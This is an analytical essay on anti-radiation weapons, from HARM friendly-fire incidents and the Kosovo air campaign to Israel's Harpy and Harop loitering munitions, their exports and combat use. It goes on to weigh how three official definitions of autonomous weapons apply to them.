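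The second happened at night over Iraq in early 1991. An American F-4G, an aircraft specialised for attacking radars, was protecting a pair of B-52 bombers flying a few hundred feet above the desert. The F-4G's crew fired a HARM, which exploded just behind one of the bombers. The blast tore away most of the structure behind the tail fin, including the gun system, and the bomber dropped almost to the ground before its crew regained control. They landed in Saudi Arabia, and nobody was hurt.

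Accounts of the cause differ. According to The War Zone, the F-4G crew most likely detected a real anti-aircraft gun radar and fired without first identifying its exact type. The library grouped several gun radars with similar signatures under one general label, and the bomber's tail radar apparently fell under it too. The missile would then have been launched at a real enemy radar but found a friendly one that also matched. Others say that the crew mistook the bomber's radar for an Iraqi one from the start, or that the missile followed the bomber's missile-warning radar rather than its gun radar. In every version, either the crew or the seeker mistook an American radar for an Iraqi one. If the broad label was the cause, the seeker worked as designed, and the error was in the library.

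The third missile was a HARM that lost its target's signal. A NATO jet fired it in self-defence on the evening of 28 April 1999, after a Yugoslav radar locked on to the jet. It landed in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, which was not at war. It injured nobody but wrecked a house, which was empty according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*. NATO's spokesman said the missile strayed after the radar was turned off, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times suspected that the Yugoslavs had provoked the shot near the border and then switched off the radar on purpose. They offered no evidence, and Yugoslav crews had a good reason to switch off anyway. HARM's memory was supposed to keep it heading for the radar, and NATO's statement did not explain why the missile instead landed at least 30 miles inside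 another country.

Other missiles strayed too. A British minister said that June that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria, five of them from NATO aircraft, and that no one was injured (Hansard (1999)). The minister did not say in that answer how many of the five were HARMs.

In the fourth case, an American aircraft fired at an American radar that was a threat to it. On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, the radar of a Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar, US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, a defence official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

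The F-16 pilot and the HARM missile are hard to blame for the strike on the Patriot radar. The Patriot battery made the first error by preparing to fire at a friendly aircraft, and the HARM disabled a radar that might have guided a missile to the F-16. One expert said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi, but did the right thing by firing. A Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew, and another shot down a US Navy jet about ten days later, killing its pilot.

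AARGM's avoidance zones would have helped in only some of these cases. A zone along the Bulgarian border might well have saved the house in Sofia. A zone around the Patriot would have worked only if planners knew where the battery was, and it might have led to the pilot's death. The *Worden* and the B-52 were moving, so a zone drawn before take-off would have needed to cover everywhere they might go.

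Four known mistakes are few compared with the more than 1,200 HARMs fired in the 1991 and 1999 campaigns alone, but there were probably others. American forces investigate when a missile hits their own ship or aircraft, and reporters write about one that lands in a friendly capital. A HARM that missed a radar in Serbia and hit a farmhouse would have been much less likely to be recorded.

### Few hits over Kosovo

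During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo and Serbia in 1999, its aircraft faced two main types of radar-guided anti-aircraft missile, the SA-3 and the more mobile SA-6, both of Soviet design. The table combines figures from *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* with Pentagon numbers from June 1999 that Air & Space Forces Magazine published.

| Target | HARMs fired | Fire-control radars estimated before the war | Units reported destroyed, by any weapon |
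|---|---|---|---|
| SA-6 | 389 | 25 | 3 batteries |
| SA-3 | 208 | 16 | 10 battalions |
| Early-warning radars | 125 | No figure | No figure |
| Unknown | 20 | No figure | No figure |

(The categories add up to 742, one short of the stated total.)

These sources don't include a count of the radars that HARM itself destroyed. The last column shows losses of missile units, and aircraft destroyed some of those with bombs, including B-2 bombers that hit two SA-3 sites. Even if HARMs destroyed all three SA-6 batteries, NATO fired about 130 missiles for each, and the true figure may be higher. NATO fired about half as many HARMs at the SA-3 units, but those units suffered far heavier losses, which suggests that mobility mattered more than the number of missiles fired. The SA-6 crews could shoot and then move before NATO responded.

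HARM, then, performed poorly at destroying radars. But most of these missions were meant for suppression, which means keeping air defences from working while other aircraft attack. A radar-guided missile needs its radar during the engagement, so if the crew switches the radar off to save it from a HARM, the aircraft overhead gets much the same protection, for the moment, as if the HARM had hit. The shot that landed in Sofia may have succeeded in this sense, because the radar that had locked on to the NATO jet stopped transmitting.

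The Gulf War provided the clearest example. Coalition aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours, and by the sixth day emissions from Iraqi air-defence radars had fallen by 95%, according to Lambeth in a later article on the Kosovo campaign. Most of that drop must have come from fear, since Iraqi crews had learned that transmitting invited an attack. American pilots announced a HARM launch over the radio with the word "Magnum", and a false call was often enough to make a radar crew switch off.

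Over Kosovo, the Serbs fired about 665 SA-3 and SA-6 surface-to-air missiles but shot down only two aircraft. Most of the missiles from fixed sites flew without radar guidance. Lambeth reports an allegation that one of the two aircraft, an F-117 stealth aircraft, was shot down after commanders had recalled nearby F-16s carrying HARM anti-radiation missiles. The F-16s might have kept the missile battery from turning on its radar.

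HARM was only one of the things that protected NATO aircraft. NATO also jammed the radars, towed 1,479 decoys behind its aircraft and kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet, though mainly to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles. F-16 crews usually took longer to detect a launch and fire back than the Serbian missile took to reach its target, so a pilot already under attack mostly had to manage without their help. As with the jammers and fighters at Anzio, the available figures do not separate these effects.

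The Serbs also gained something by staying silent. ADBR's *An analysis of NATO electronic warfare operations over the Balkans* describes the same trade-off in Bosnia four years earlier, when keeping the radars off stopped the defenders from making full use of their missiles but prevented NATO from wearing them down. In 1999 the NATO air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, gradually concluded that the Serbs "were going to try to survive". McLaughlin, in *Hostile Airspace*, an article for a US Air Force history office, points out that the Serbs fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first. They had fired only a few on the first night, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. But NATO never put the air defense system out of action, and surveillance aircraft had to keep their distance throughout the war.

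This kind of suppression has to be kept up, because a HARM is in the air for only a minute or two and a crew that has switched off its radar can switch it on again when the aircraft carrying the missiles leaves. NATO therefore needed 48 F-16s and 30 Prowler jamming aircraft, along with German and Italian Tornados, to keep coming back for 78 days.

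## What does a loitering weapon such as Harpy add?

Harpy mainly adds time in the air. A HARM comes down within minutes, but Harpy, a small propeller-driven aircraft, can circle for hours until a radar comes on, then attack it. The crew doesn't have to know where the radars are before launching it. Judging by the maker's public documents, the crew can't call it back after launch.

### Where the design came from

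The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. One response was to send crews known as Wild Weasels to provoke missile batteries into using their radars, so that other aircraft could attack the batteries. A drone could take over that job without risking a pilot. Israel had great success against air defences over Lebanon in 1982 by combining decoy drones with anti-radiation missiles. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI traces Harpy to that experience in its 2017 survey, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*.

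South Africa and West Germany also worked on loitering drones. The South African company Kentron designed the ARD-10 and sold the design in the late 1980s to Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which first tested Harpy in 1989. In West Germany, the aircraft maker Dornier began work in the mid-1980s on the Drohne Anti-Radar, a truck-launched drone that could fly for about three hours. Its crew would load the target signatures before launch, much as Harpy's does. Dornier never produced a workable seeker, and Germany ended the project in 1994, when the Soviet air defences it was meant to attack were no longer the main worry.

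By one account, the German design then went to Israel and became Harpy, but Harpy had first flown five years earlier, and China bought some in the year the German project ended. German work may have gone into later versions. The South African story fits the dates better, though IAI claims the invention as its own in *Loitering Munitions*, a sponsored article in Naval News.

The American equivalent was Tacit Rainbow, an unmanned jet that Northrop designed to circle at high altitude and dive on radars, but the United States cancelled it. Britain also started and dropped loitering weapons that could attack without an operator, which left Israel to dominate the market. SIPRI attributes several of the Western cancellations partly to controversy over autonomous targeting, and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. That explanation probably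 applies better to later American designs for attacking vehicles than to Dornier's drone, whose seeker didn't work.

### A mission from planning to dive

People make nearly all their decisions about a Harpy before launch. Planners choose its route, the area in which it will circle, the radar signatures it will accept and their order of priority. They rely on what they know at the time about enemy radars, friendly units and civilians in the area, which may be very little. IAI advertises on its product page that crews can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

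A commander then decides whether and when to launch, which, going by IAI's documents, is the last decision anyone on the launching side makes. A battery of Harpy NG, the "new generation" version IAI unveiled in 2016, has three launchers with 12 weapons each, according to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*. One order could therefore put 36 weapons in the air. A booster rocket pushes each Harpy out of its canister, the wings unfold and a piston engine takes over.

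The weapon flies to its area by satellite navigation or along a preset route and begins to search. When the seeker picks up a radar with a listed signature, the processor ranks it by the planners' priorities. Nobody on the launching side sees the signal. As with a pre-briefed HARM, an enemy operator completes the selection by turning on a radar, possibly without knowing that anything is overhead.

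Harpy then dives almost vertically, so most air-defence systems cannot detect or engage it. The warhead explodes just above the radar to do as much damage as possible to the antenna and the facilities around it, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. The blast would also injure or kill anyone standing there.

If the radar goes silent during the dive, Harpy automatically breaks off and goes back to circling and searching, while HARM carries on towards the radar's last known position. Breaking off seems safer for a suburb like the one in Sofia that a stray HARM hit in 1999, but it leaves Harpy in the air with its warhead and perhaps several hours of fuel.

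If no listed radar comes on, the original Harpy destroys itself over a place that planners chose hours earlier. Crews can program Harpy NG with several scenarios, so that it attacks a secondary target or crashes in a set area if it does not find its primary target.

### Whether anyone can stop it

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Neither the brochure nor IAI's product page lists a datalink or an abort command. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because IAI's brochures from the same autumn advertise abort commands for two related weapons, Harop and Mini Harpy. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, makes clear that "abort" in published descriptions of Harpy means the weapon's automatic response to a radar that has shut down.

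The aviation magazine Flight International, however, reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink and a second, optical sensor. Crews would launch a "squadron" of them, and a ground station or an aircraft would then send updates and assign targets. The magazine also reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for this version. But in January 2005 it still described the datalink as a future feature. IAI may have delivered a few such weapons, or it may have used the work only in later products.

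Sources disagree most about Harpy NG. SIPRI says it has both an operator mode and an autonomous one, whereas Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) describes it only as autonomous. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) says that even the ordinary Harpy has video cameras an operator can steer by, but this looks like a confusion with Harop.

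| Weapon | What its seeker detects | Operator link | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar emissions | None in IAI's brochure | Apparently not |
| Harpy NG | Radar emissions, over a wider range of frequencies | SIPRI reports one, Defense Update does not | Disputed, probably not |
| Harop | Visible light and infrared | Two-way link with video | Yes, while the link works |
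| Mini Harpy | Radar emissions, visible light and infrared | Two-way link with video | Yes, while the link works |

### Minutes and hours

According to Brookings, a HARM covers its full range of some 55 miles in about four and a half minutes, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Ynetnews gives Harpy NG about nine hours in the air, 40% more than the previous model, which implies more than six hours for that model. Defense Update gives Harpy NG about six hours of loitering. Part of the gap may arise because the Ynetnews figure covers the whole flight. At the average speed Ynetnews gives, 120 kilometres per hour, the weapon needs an hour and forty minutes to reach an area 200 kilometres away, which leaves a little over seven hours to search.

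Nine hours is 120 times as long as four and a half minutes. A Harpy NG launched at six in the morning could still attack at three in the afternoon, based on what the crew knew about the area before launch. By then, a friendly battery might have set up its own radar there, or the two sides might have agreed to a ceasefire. With the anti-ship Tomahawk, old information enlarged the area in which the target might be. Harpy's search area stays the size that people set, but what is inside it can change during the flight.

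The weapon may also meet more radars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy radar on the list comes on in the area once every five hours on average. A radar that also matches, but that the crew would not want to hit, comes on once every twenty hours. This might be a friendly radar, or one on a neutral ship. If both come on at random and the weapon successfully attacks the first one it detects, the chance of hitting the wrong radar within T hours is

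w/(w + r) × (1 − e^−(w + r)T)

where w and r are the hourly rates for wrong and right radars, here 0.05 and 0.2.

| Time spent searching | Hits the intended kind of radar | Hits a wrong one | Finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 1.5% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 2.5 hours | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| 6 hours | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| 9 hours | 72% | 18% | 11% |

(The last row adds up to more than 100% because of rounding. The first row also understates what a HARM can do, since crews usually fire one when a radar is already transmitting or when they expect it to come on soon.)

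In this example, one strike in five hits the wrong radar, however long the weapon stays up. Staying up longer makes both correct and mistaken strikes more likely, and a military would want the weapon for the extra hits on enemy radars.

Each strike becomes more likely to hit the wrong radar when the area changes after launch. If friendly troops move in during the sixth hour with a matching radar that comes on as often as the enemy's, wrong strikes outnumber right ones from then on. The crew may know about the move but have no way to send that information to the weapon. Firing many weapons at once creates a similar problem, because the first few may destroy most of the enemy radars and leave a larger share of wrong radars for those still circling to find.

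Brookings likens loitering munitions to airborne mines, because people place them in an area and something about the target sets them off. The comparison fits the trigger, but a Harpy runs out of fuel the same day it is launched, while a landmine can stay dangerous for decades. A Harpy also searches a far larger area than a mine does, so whoever launches one has more ground to assess.

Harpy trades speed for endurance. The Aviationist lists the current version's top speed as 225 knots and its maximum altitude as 15,000 feet. At that speed, a dive from that height takes about 40 seconds, but the Serbian radar crews of 1999 transmitted for about 20 seconds at a time. A real dive may be faster, but Harpy would probably have struggled to destroy those radars too. It would still have given the crews a reason to avoid transmitting for a whole afternoon, without the large force of aircraft that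 NATO had to keep sending.

### Why later versions have an operator

IAI began developing Harop in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. It looks much like Harpy and uses the same launch canisters, but it has a daylight and infrared camera instead of a radar seeker. The weapon flies to a holding area by itself. An operator, who may be monitoring several at once, then directs one towards a target area, picks out a target on the video and orders the attack. Until shortly before impact, the operator can break off the dive and send the weapon back to circling.

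A camera can find things that Harpy cannot, including a radar that is switched off. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists tanks, command posts and supply depots among its targets, none of which has to transmit. These are also harder than a radar to recognise by a simple rule, and more likely to be near civilians. An IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* gave reduced collateral damage as the benefit of putting an operator in the attack. IAI has an interest in presenting Harop this way, but the claim is plausible because a person watching live video can notice a bus beside the target, which a radar receiver cannot detect.

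The drawback is that the operator needs a working link. IAI writes in the brochure that Harop overcomes communication problems through its immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but satellite navigation only provides the weapon's position. A Harop with an exact position may still be unable to send anyone a picture. In its sponsored article, IAI also claims 98% mission success for Harops amid electronic countermeasures that kept other loitering munitions on the ground. The figure is weak evidence because IAI doesn't name the war or define success.

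The Harop's link to its operator may fail even without jamming. The Aviationist gives the link's range as about 200 kilometres. At that distance, the curve of the earth hides anything below roughly 2,400 metres from an antenna at ground level, so a diving Harop would lose its direct link well before impact. An operator that far away could call off the attack at the last moment only through a relay or a satellite. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* reports a satellite link, which gets around the horizon, but an enemy can still jam it.

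SIPRI writes that Harop can also attack radars by itself, like an anti-radiation missile. This is hard to reconcile with IAI's description, in which a camera replaced the radar seeker. If IAI's description is right, a Harop that has lost contact with its operator has nobody to choose its target and probably doesn't attack.

Mini Harpy, which IAI launched in 2019, has both an anti-radar seeker and a camera. It is much smaller than Harpy, at about 50 kilograms, and IAI's figures for its endurance range from one hour to two. The anti-radar seeker can detect signals from anywhere in the hemisphere around the weapon and point the camera at their source. The operator can then look at the source before approving an attack, and can continue by camera if the radar shuts down, according to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025).

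IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises both "automatic search and engagement" and a "Man in the Loop", and the company's product page offers fully autonomous operation as an option. According to The Aviationist, the weapon can pick out a transmitting radar without help, but the operator can stop the attack at any stage. Jamming the link probably prevents an attack that needs the operator's approval, but in autonomous mode the attack may go ahead with the operator unable to stop it. Engineers could program the weapon to break off if the link fails, but IAI does not specify in the brochure whether they have.

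Most makers have followed Harop in keeping an operator link. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a 2023 report by political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, found that companies advertise most loitering munitions with a two-way link, human approval of each strike and a way to call it off. Harpy, the oldest of the family still on sale, is one of the exceptions.

### Exports, and the quarrel over China's Harpys

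*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as foreign users of Harpy. Defense Update adds Chile. Harop's buyers include Azerbaijan, India, Morocco and Turkey, and Dominguez and Lappin (2021) reported further sales in Asia, including a ship-launched version. Germany ordered Harops in 2009 and tested them alongside a surveillance drone, but in the end did not buy the combined system.

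The sale to China caused the most trouble. China bought its Harpys in 1994 for around $55 million and signed a contract with IAI in 2003 to upgrade them. The United States demanded that Israel scrap the upgrade because it feared that China would use the weapons against Taiwanese and American forces in a war over Taiwan. It could not object on the ground that Harpy contained American-made subsystems, because it had none.

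Israeli officials said IAI was only refurbishing old drones that Israel had exported with American consent, according to Flight Daily News. American officials believed the Israelis had lied to them about an upgrade, and Washington reportedly suspended work on several joint projects. It also withheld sensitive information about the F-35 fighter, which Israel was helping to develop. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reported a settlement that May under which IAI would not upgrade the drones and the United States would stop insisting that Israel confiscate them. China got its old Harpys back, and Israel returned to the F-35 programme that November.

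The two governments were arguing about who should have a better Harpy, and neither seems to have objected to the weapon attacking without an operator. Flight International's reports suggest that the upgrade was the version with a datalink. If so, the United States blocked a change that would have given Chinese crews more control over each attack. The change would also have made the weapon more dangerous to American radars, which was presumably Washington's main concern.

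Taiwan has since built a very similar weapon, the radar-homing Chien Hsiang. Its state weapons institute displayed the munition in 2017 and put it into production in 2019. Watts and Bode give it a range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of five hours. They note that it has been described as a near-copy of Harpy, though the institute's officials call the resemblance coincidental. If the target radar switches off, the Chien Hsiang can reportedly keep circling for more than 500 kilometres of flight in case the radar comes back on. The institute planned to build 104 under a programme that Watts and Bode put at about $2.5 billion. That works out to some $24 million each, so the budget probably covers much more than those 104 aircraft.

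It is less clear whether China copied the Harpys it bought. Watts and Bode catalogue Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901 and the WS-43, but class them as weapons against people and armoured vehicles. The only three anti-radar weapons they list are Harpy, Harop and the Chien Hsiang. North Korea has shown what appears to be an unlicensed copy of Harop.

### What is known about use in combat

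The public evidence that Harpy has attacked autonomously in war so far comes mostly from its maker, IAI. IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy and uses the same words for Harop, but names no war in either brochure. It also claims more than 40 years of field experience for Harpy, though it first tested the weapon only 36 years before the brochure appeared. Neither SIPRI nor Watts and Bode record a specific Harpy strike with a date and a target. Israel or another user may well have kept such strikes secret.

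Harop's use in combat is much better documented. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both sides claimed. SIPRI lists six targets, including artillery, air-defence systems and a bus full of Armenian volunteers. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said the strike on the bus killed seven people. Azerbaijani forces reportedly used the operator-controlled mode, so people probably chose these targets on video.

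Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war, this time to destroy air-defence systems, and a presidential adviser, Hikmet Hajiyev, praised them as very effective. Brookings drew from the war a lesson about the value of "radar-seeking drones". However, these attacks are weak evidence that any weapon selected a radar by itself, because IAI describes Harop as finding its targets by camera, and an operator can find a radar on video without the weapon homing on its signal. Neither Watts and Bode nor Defense Update names Azerbaijan as a Harpy customer.

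Part of the confusion comes from the specialist literature. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say Harop homes in on radar signals without human intervention, alongside IAI's description of the system, which includes a camera and an operator. They warn that open sources on autonomy can be vague and contradictory, and that a feature described in a brochure may never have been fielded.

It is harder to tell which weapon was used in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, because India owns both Harpy and Harop. Reports named Harop among the Israeli-made drones that India used against military targets in Pakistani cities, including Karachi, Lahore and Rawalpindi. Pakistan said it had destroyed most of the drones, and its security sources said 77 Indian drones had been brought down. If some were Harpys, India might have attacked radars without an operator choosing each one, but the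 reports that name a type point to Harop. Wreckage might not settle the question, because Harpy NG uses Harop's airframe. An investigator would need to find enough of the nose to see whether it had held a camera or a radar seeker.

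## Do present definitions count these weapons as autonomous?

Three definitions dominate the debate over autonomous weapons, and all three cover a Harpy searching for radars but not a Javelin locked on to one tank. The oldest is the Pentagon's, in a directive on autonomy in weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has its own description, and in September 2026 a group of government experts at the UN in Geneva adopted another, in paragraph 25 of its report. It is much less clear whether the definitions cover an anti-ship missile fired over the horizon or a HARM fired at a radar that is not yet transmitting. In those cases, much depends on what the crew knew and intended when it fired.

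In the United States, the label "autonomous" determines whether a new weapon needs approval from senior officials. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the label also contributed to a public rupture in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive used the term "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon used "autonomous weapon systems", which meant something different.

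All three definitions rely on the word "select", which has no agreed meaning. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to find tanks in a valley, and it attacks one of the five there. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes two readings of "select" in such a case. Selection may include both the operator's choice of tanks as the type of target and the weapon's choice of this tank, so the weapon did only part of the selecting. Or it may mean only the weapon's choice, so the definition leaves out what the operator contributed.

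### The Pentagon's directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on capability and the second on intended use, so a missile that can find its own target can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen one for it.

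The directive counts fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the operator's chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. A Javelin gunner satisfies this before firing, because the seeker has already locked on to the chosen vehicle. With lock-on after launch, the missile's category depends on factors outside the missile itself, namely the route, the timing and the quality of the target report.

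The word "maximise" sets no minimum. In the earlier example of a missile searching for a ship, the chance that the first ship it found was the right one fell to 3% when the target report was an hour old at launch. A crew that did its best with the old report could argue that it had met the condition. Such a crew seems to have chosen a patch of sea rather than a particular ship, but the directive doesn't distinguish between the two.

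The phrase "specific target groups" can be read even more broadly. In the Navy's simulation of the anti-ship Tomahawk, more missiles hit other enemy ships than hit the intended one. If the crews had named the whole enemy formation as their target, many of those mistakes would have counted as hits on a selected group.

The same flexibility helps in classifying HARM. When a crew fires at a known radar site and expects the radar to come on, it has selected an individual target, and the missile looks semi-autonomous. Many of the pre-emptive shots around Belgrade in 1999 are harder to classify. Their target could be described as "the SA-3 batteries defending Belgrade", which could pass as a specific target group because those were real units that planners were trying to track, or as "any SA-3 radar that comes on near Belgrade", which sounds more like a target class. HARM went into full production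 almost thirty years before the directive existed, so it didn't have to pass the directive's review.

Harpy clearly counts as autonomous under present definitions, because it selects the radar it attacks. If a US military service wanted to buy it, senior officials would have to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would take part in both decisions, joined by the Pentagon's head of research for the first and its head of acquisition for the second.

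Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones do not need this review. The exempt autonomous weapons include guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles under a person's supervision, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The review is an approval procedure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

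The 2012 version also required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons would not attack targets that no operator had selected. IAI does not specify in its brochure whether Mini Harpy would attack such targets after losing communications.

The 2023 text seems to have remained in force through 2026, since Sari still quoted it as current that summer and Horowitz and Kahn linked to it in October. But it has come under pressure from Tan (2026), who called for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and from the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which contained dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

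The general definition in one U.S. congressional bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Because it uses "or" instead of "and," it would include almost all homing missiles unless another clause exempted them. A Javelin, for example, engages its target without any help once fired.

### The Red Cross description

The ICRC, which promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. An earlier version, which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) quoted in a report, described a weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions" and included searching for and detecting a target as part of selecting it.

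These short versions differ little from the Pentagon's, but the ICRC's account of how such a weapon works sets it apart. A person activates the weapon, which later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

A Javelin gunner knows all of this, but the people who launch a Harpy know little beyond the search area and the hours when the weapon can be in the air.

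A crew that fires a HARM at an expected radar is somewhere in between. They know the place fairly well and the time to within a minute or two, but not whether a radar will come on or whether it will be the one they expected. A match with a stored signature triggers the attack. On the ICRC's account, a HARM used this way is probably an autonomous weapon.

The same goes for most anti-ship missiles that lock on after launch. The Argentine pilots whose Exocets struck *Atlantic Conveyor* in 1982 seem to have chosen a different ship. One could argue that the pilots did select a target and the missiles merely missed it. That argument is weaker when the target report is old, because the crew then knows before launch that the seeker may lock on to any of several ships.

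The ICRC has long included older weapons in the discussion. Its 2016 expert meeting included a presentation on sensor-fuzed munitions and missiles (ICRC, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016). Its description of autonomous weapons can be broad because it doesn't want to ban everything the description covers. The ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on the rest.

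### Paragraph 25

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons decides by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes the weapons that the rest of the report covers.

The wording changed repeatedly over the summer of 2026. The document list from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), includes two draft reports and a sheet, dated 31 August, of suggestions for paragraph 25 alone. The group officially adopted the report on Friday 4 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock that evening so that the session still counted as Friday's, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

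In the draft debated on 31 August, the paragraph opened by describing a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Norway called requiring all three functions together a big concession. By 4 September, the chair was quoting the paragraph with the words "is capable of".

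The two sentences of subparagraph (a) support different answers. Under the first, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", and Harpy's signature list is such a set. The second excludes a system when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets".

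Under subparagraph (b), a weapon that destroys objects but kills nobody can still fit the description, which matters for weapons aimed at radars. Subparagraph (c) allows later changes to the description.

Brazil's delegate understood the exclusion as a way to keep out fire-and-forget weapons, since they have existed for a long time. China wanted to go further and delete the sentence about potential targets, because it might cover missiles. Norway saw no harm in including such weapons, as they raise no particular concern about human control, but accepted the exclusion to reach agreement.

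Most of the argument that morning was about what "group" meant. The ICRC's delegate warned that "group of targets" might mean a category such as tanks in general. A weapon that was sent to find tanks and chose which one to attack would then fall outside the description, although the ICRC thought it should definitely be included. Pakistan similarly argued that military planners usually define groups by their characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would negate the sentence before it. The ICRC, Switzerland, Austria and others preferred "group of specific targets", while Pakistan would rather have dropped groups altogether.

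The chair kept the word order but explained it on the record shortly before adoption. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, produced by speech-recognition software, the chair said that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that decides what to engage within a class of targets is not excluded from the definition. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute the explanation.

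This explanation largely answers the ICRC's worry about tanks in general, as long as states accept it, but it doesn't settle a related legal dispute. Humanitarian law requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective, and SIPRI (2023) found that experts disagree on whether a class of targets can be one. A weapon could therefore count as autonomous under paragraph 25 because it chooses within a class, even though lawyers disagree about whether anyone may use it that way.

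### Four weapons, three definitions

The table applies each definition to a typical use of each weapon. The entries for Javelin and Harpy are fairly certain, but those for the other two weapons are a matter of judgement.

| Weapon and use | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC description | Paragraph 25, with the chair's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin, locked on to one vehicle before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Excluded |
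| Anti-ship missile fired over the horizon | Semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that the seeker meets only the chosen ship or group | Probably autonomous if the seeker may have several ships to choose from | Excluded if the crew chose a ship or formation, included if any warship will do |
| HARM fired at an expected radar | Semi-autonomous against a known site, doubtful against any radar of a type | Probably autonomous | Excluded against a known battery, included against any radar of a type |
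| Harpy sent to search an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Included, but possibly excluded if planners sent it after one known battery |

### One missile on either side of the line

The chair said on 4 September that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," and the group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose. But the exclusion depends on whether people make a particular decision about a particular attack, not on what the system can do.

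A crew might fire a HARM at a particular SA-3 battery that planners found in that morning's photographs, expecting the battery's radar to come on. On the same night, a crew might fire another HARM towards the same district in case any SA-3 radar there starts to transmit. Paragraph 25 excludes the first shot and includes the second, although both missiles carry the same signature list and search in the same way. If a different SA-3 battery two kilometres away turns on its radar first, either missile may attack it.

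Probably the best way to reconcile the two parts is to read capability as determining which weapons the paragraph can cover, and the exclusion as then removing certain uses of them. However, the draft excluded "a system" in those cases, rather than a use of one.

There is also a good argument that the answer should depend on how people use the weapon. The United States (2020) raised it with the example of a missile that can recognise, select and engage enemy tanks, and asked whether the concern was about the type of weapon or the way people use it. The original, radar-only Brimstone was such a missile. Horowitz and Kahn likewise regard autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. Sari would base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the work.

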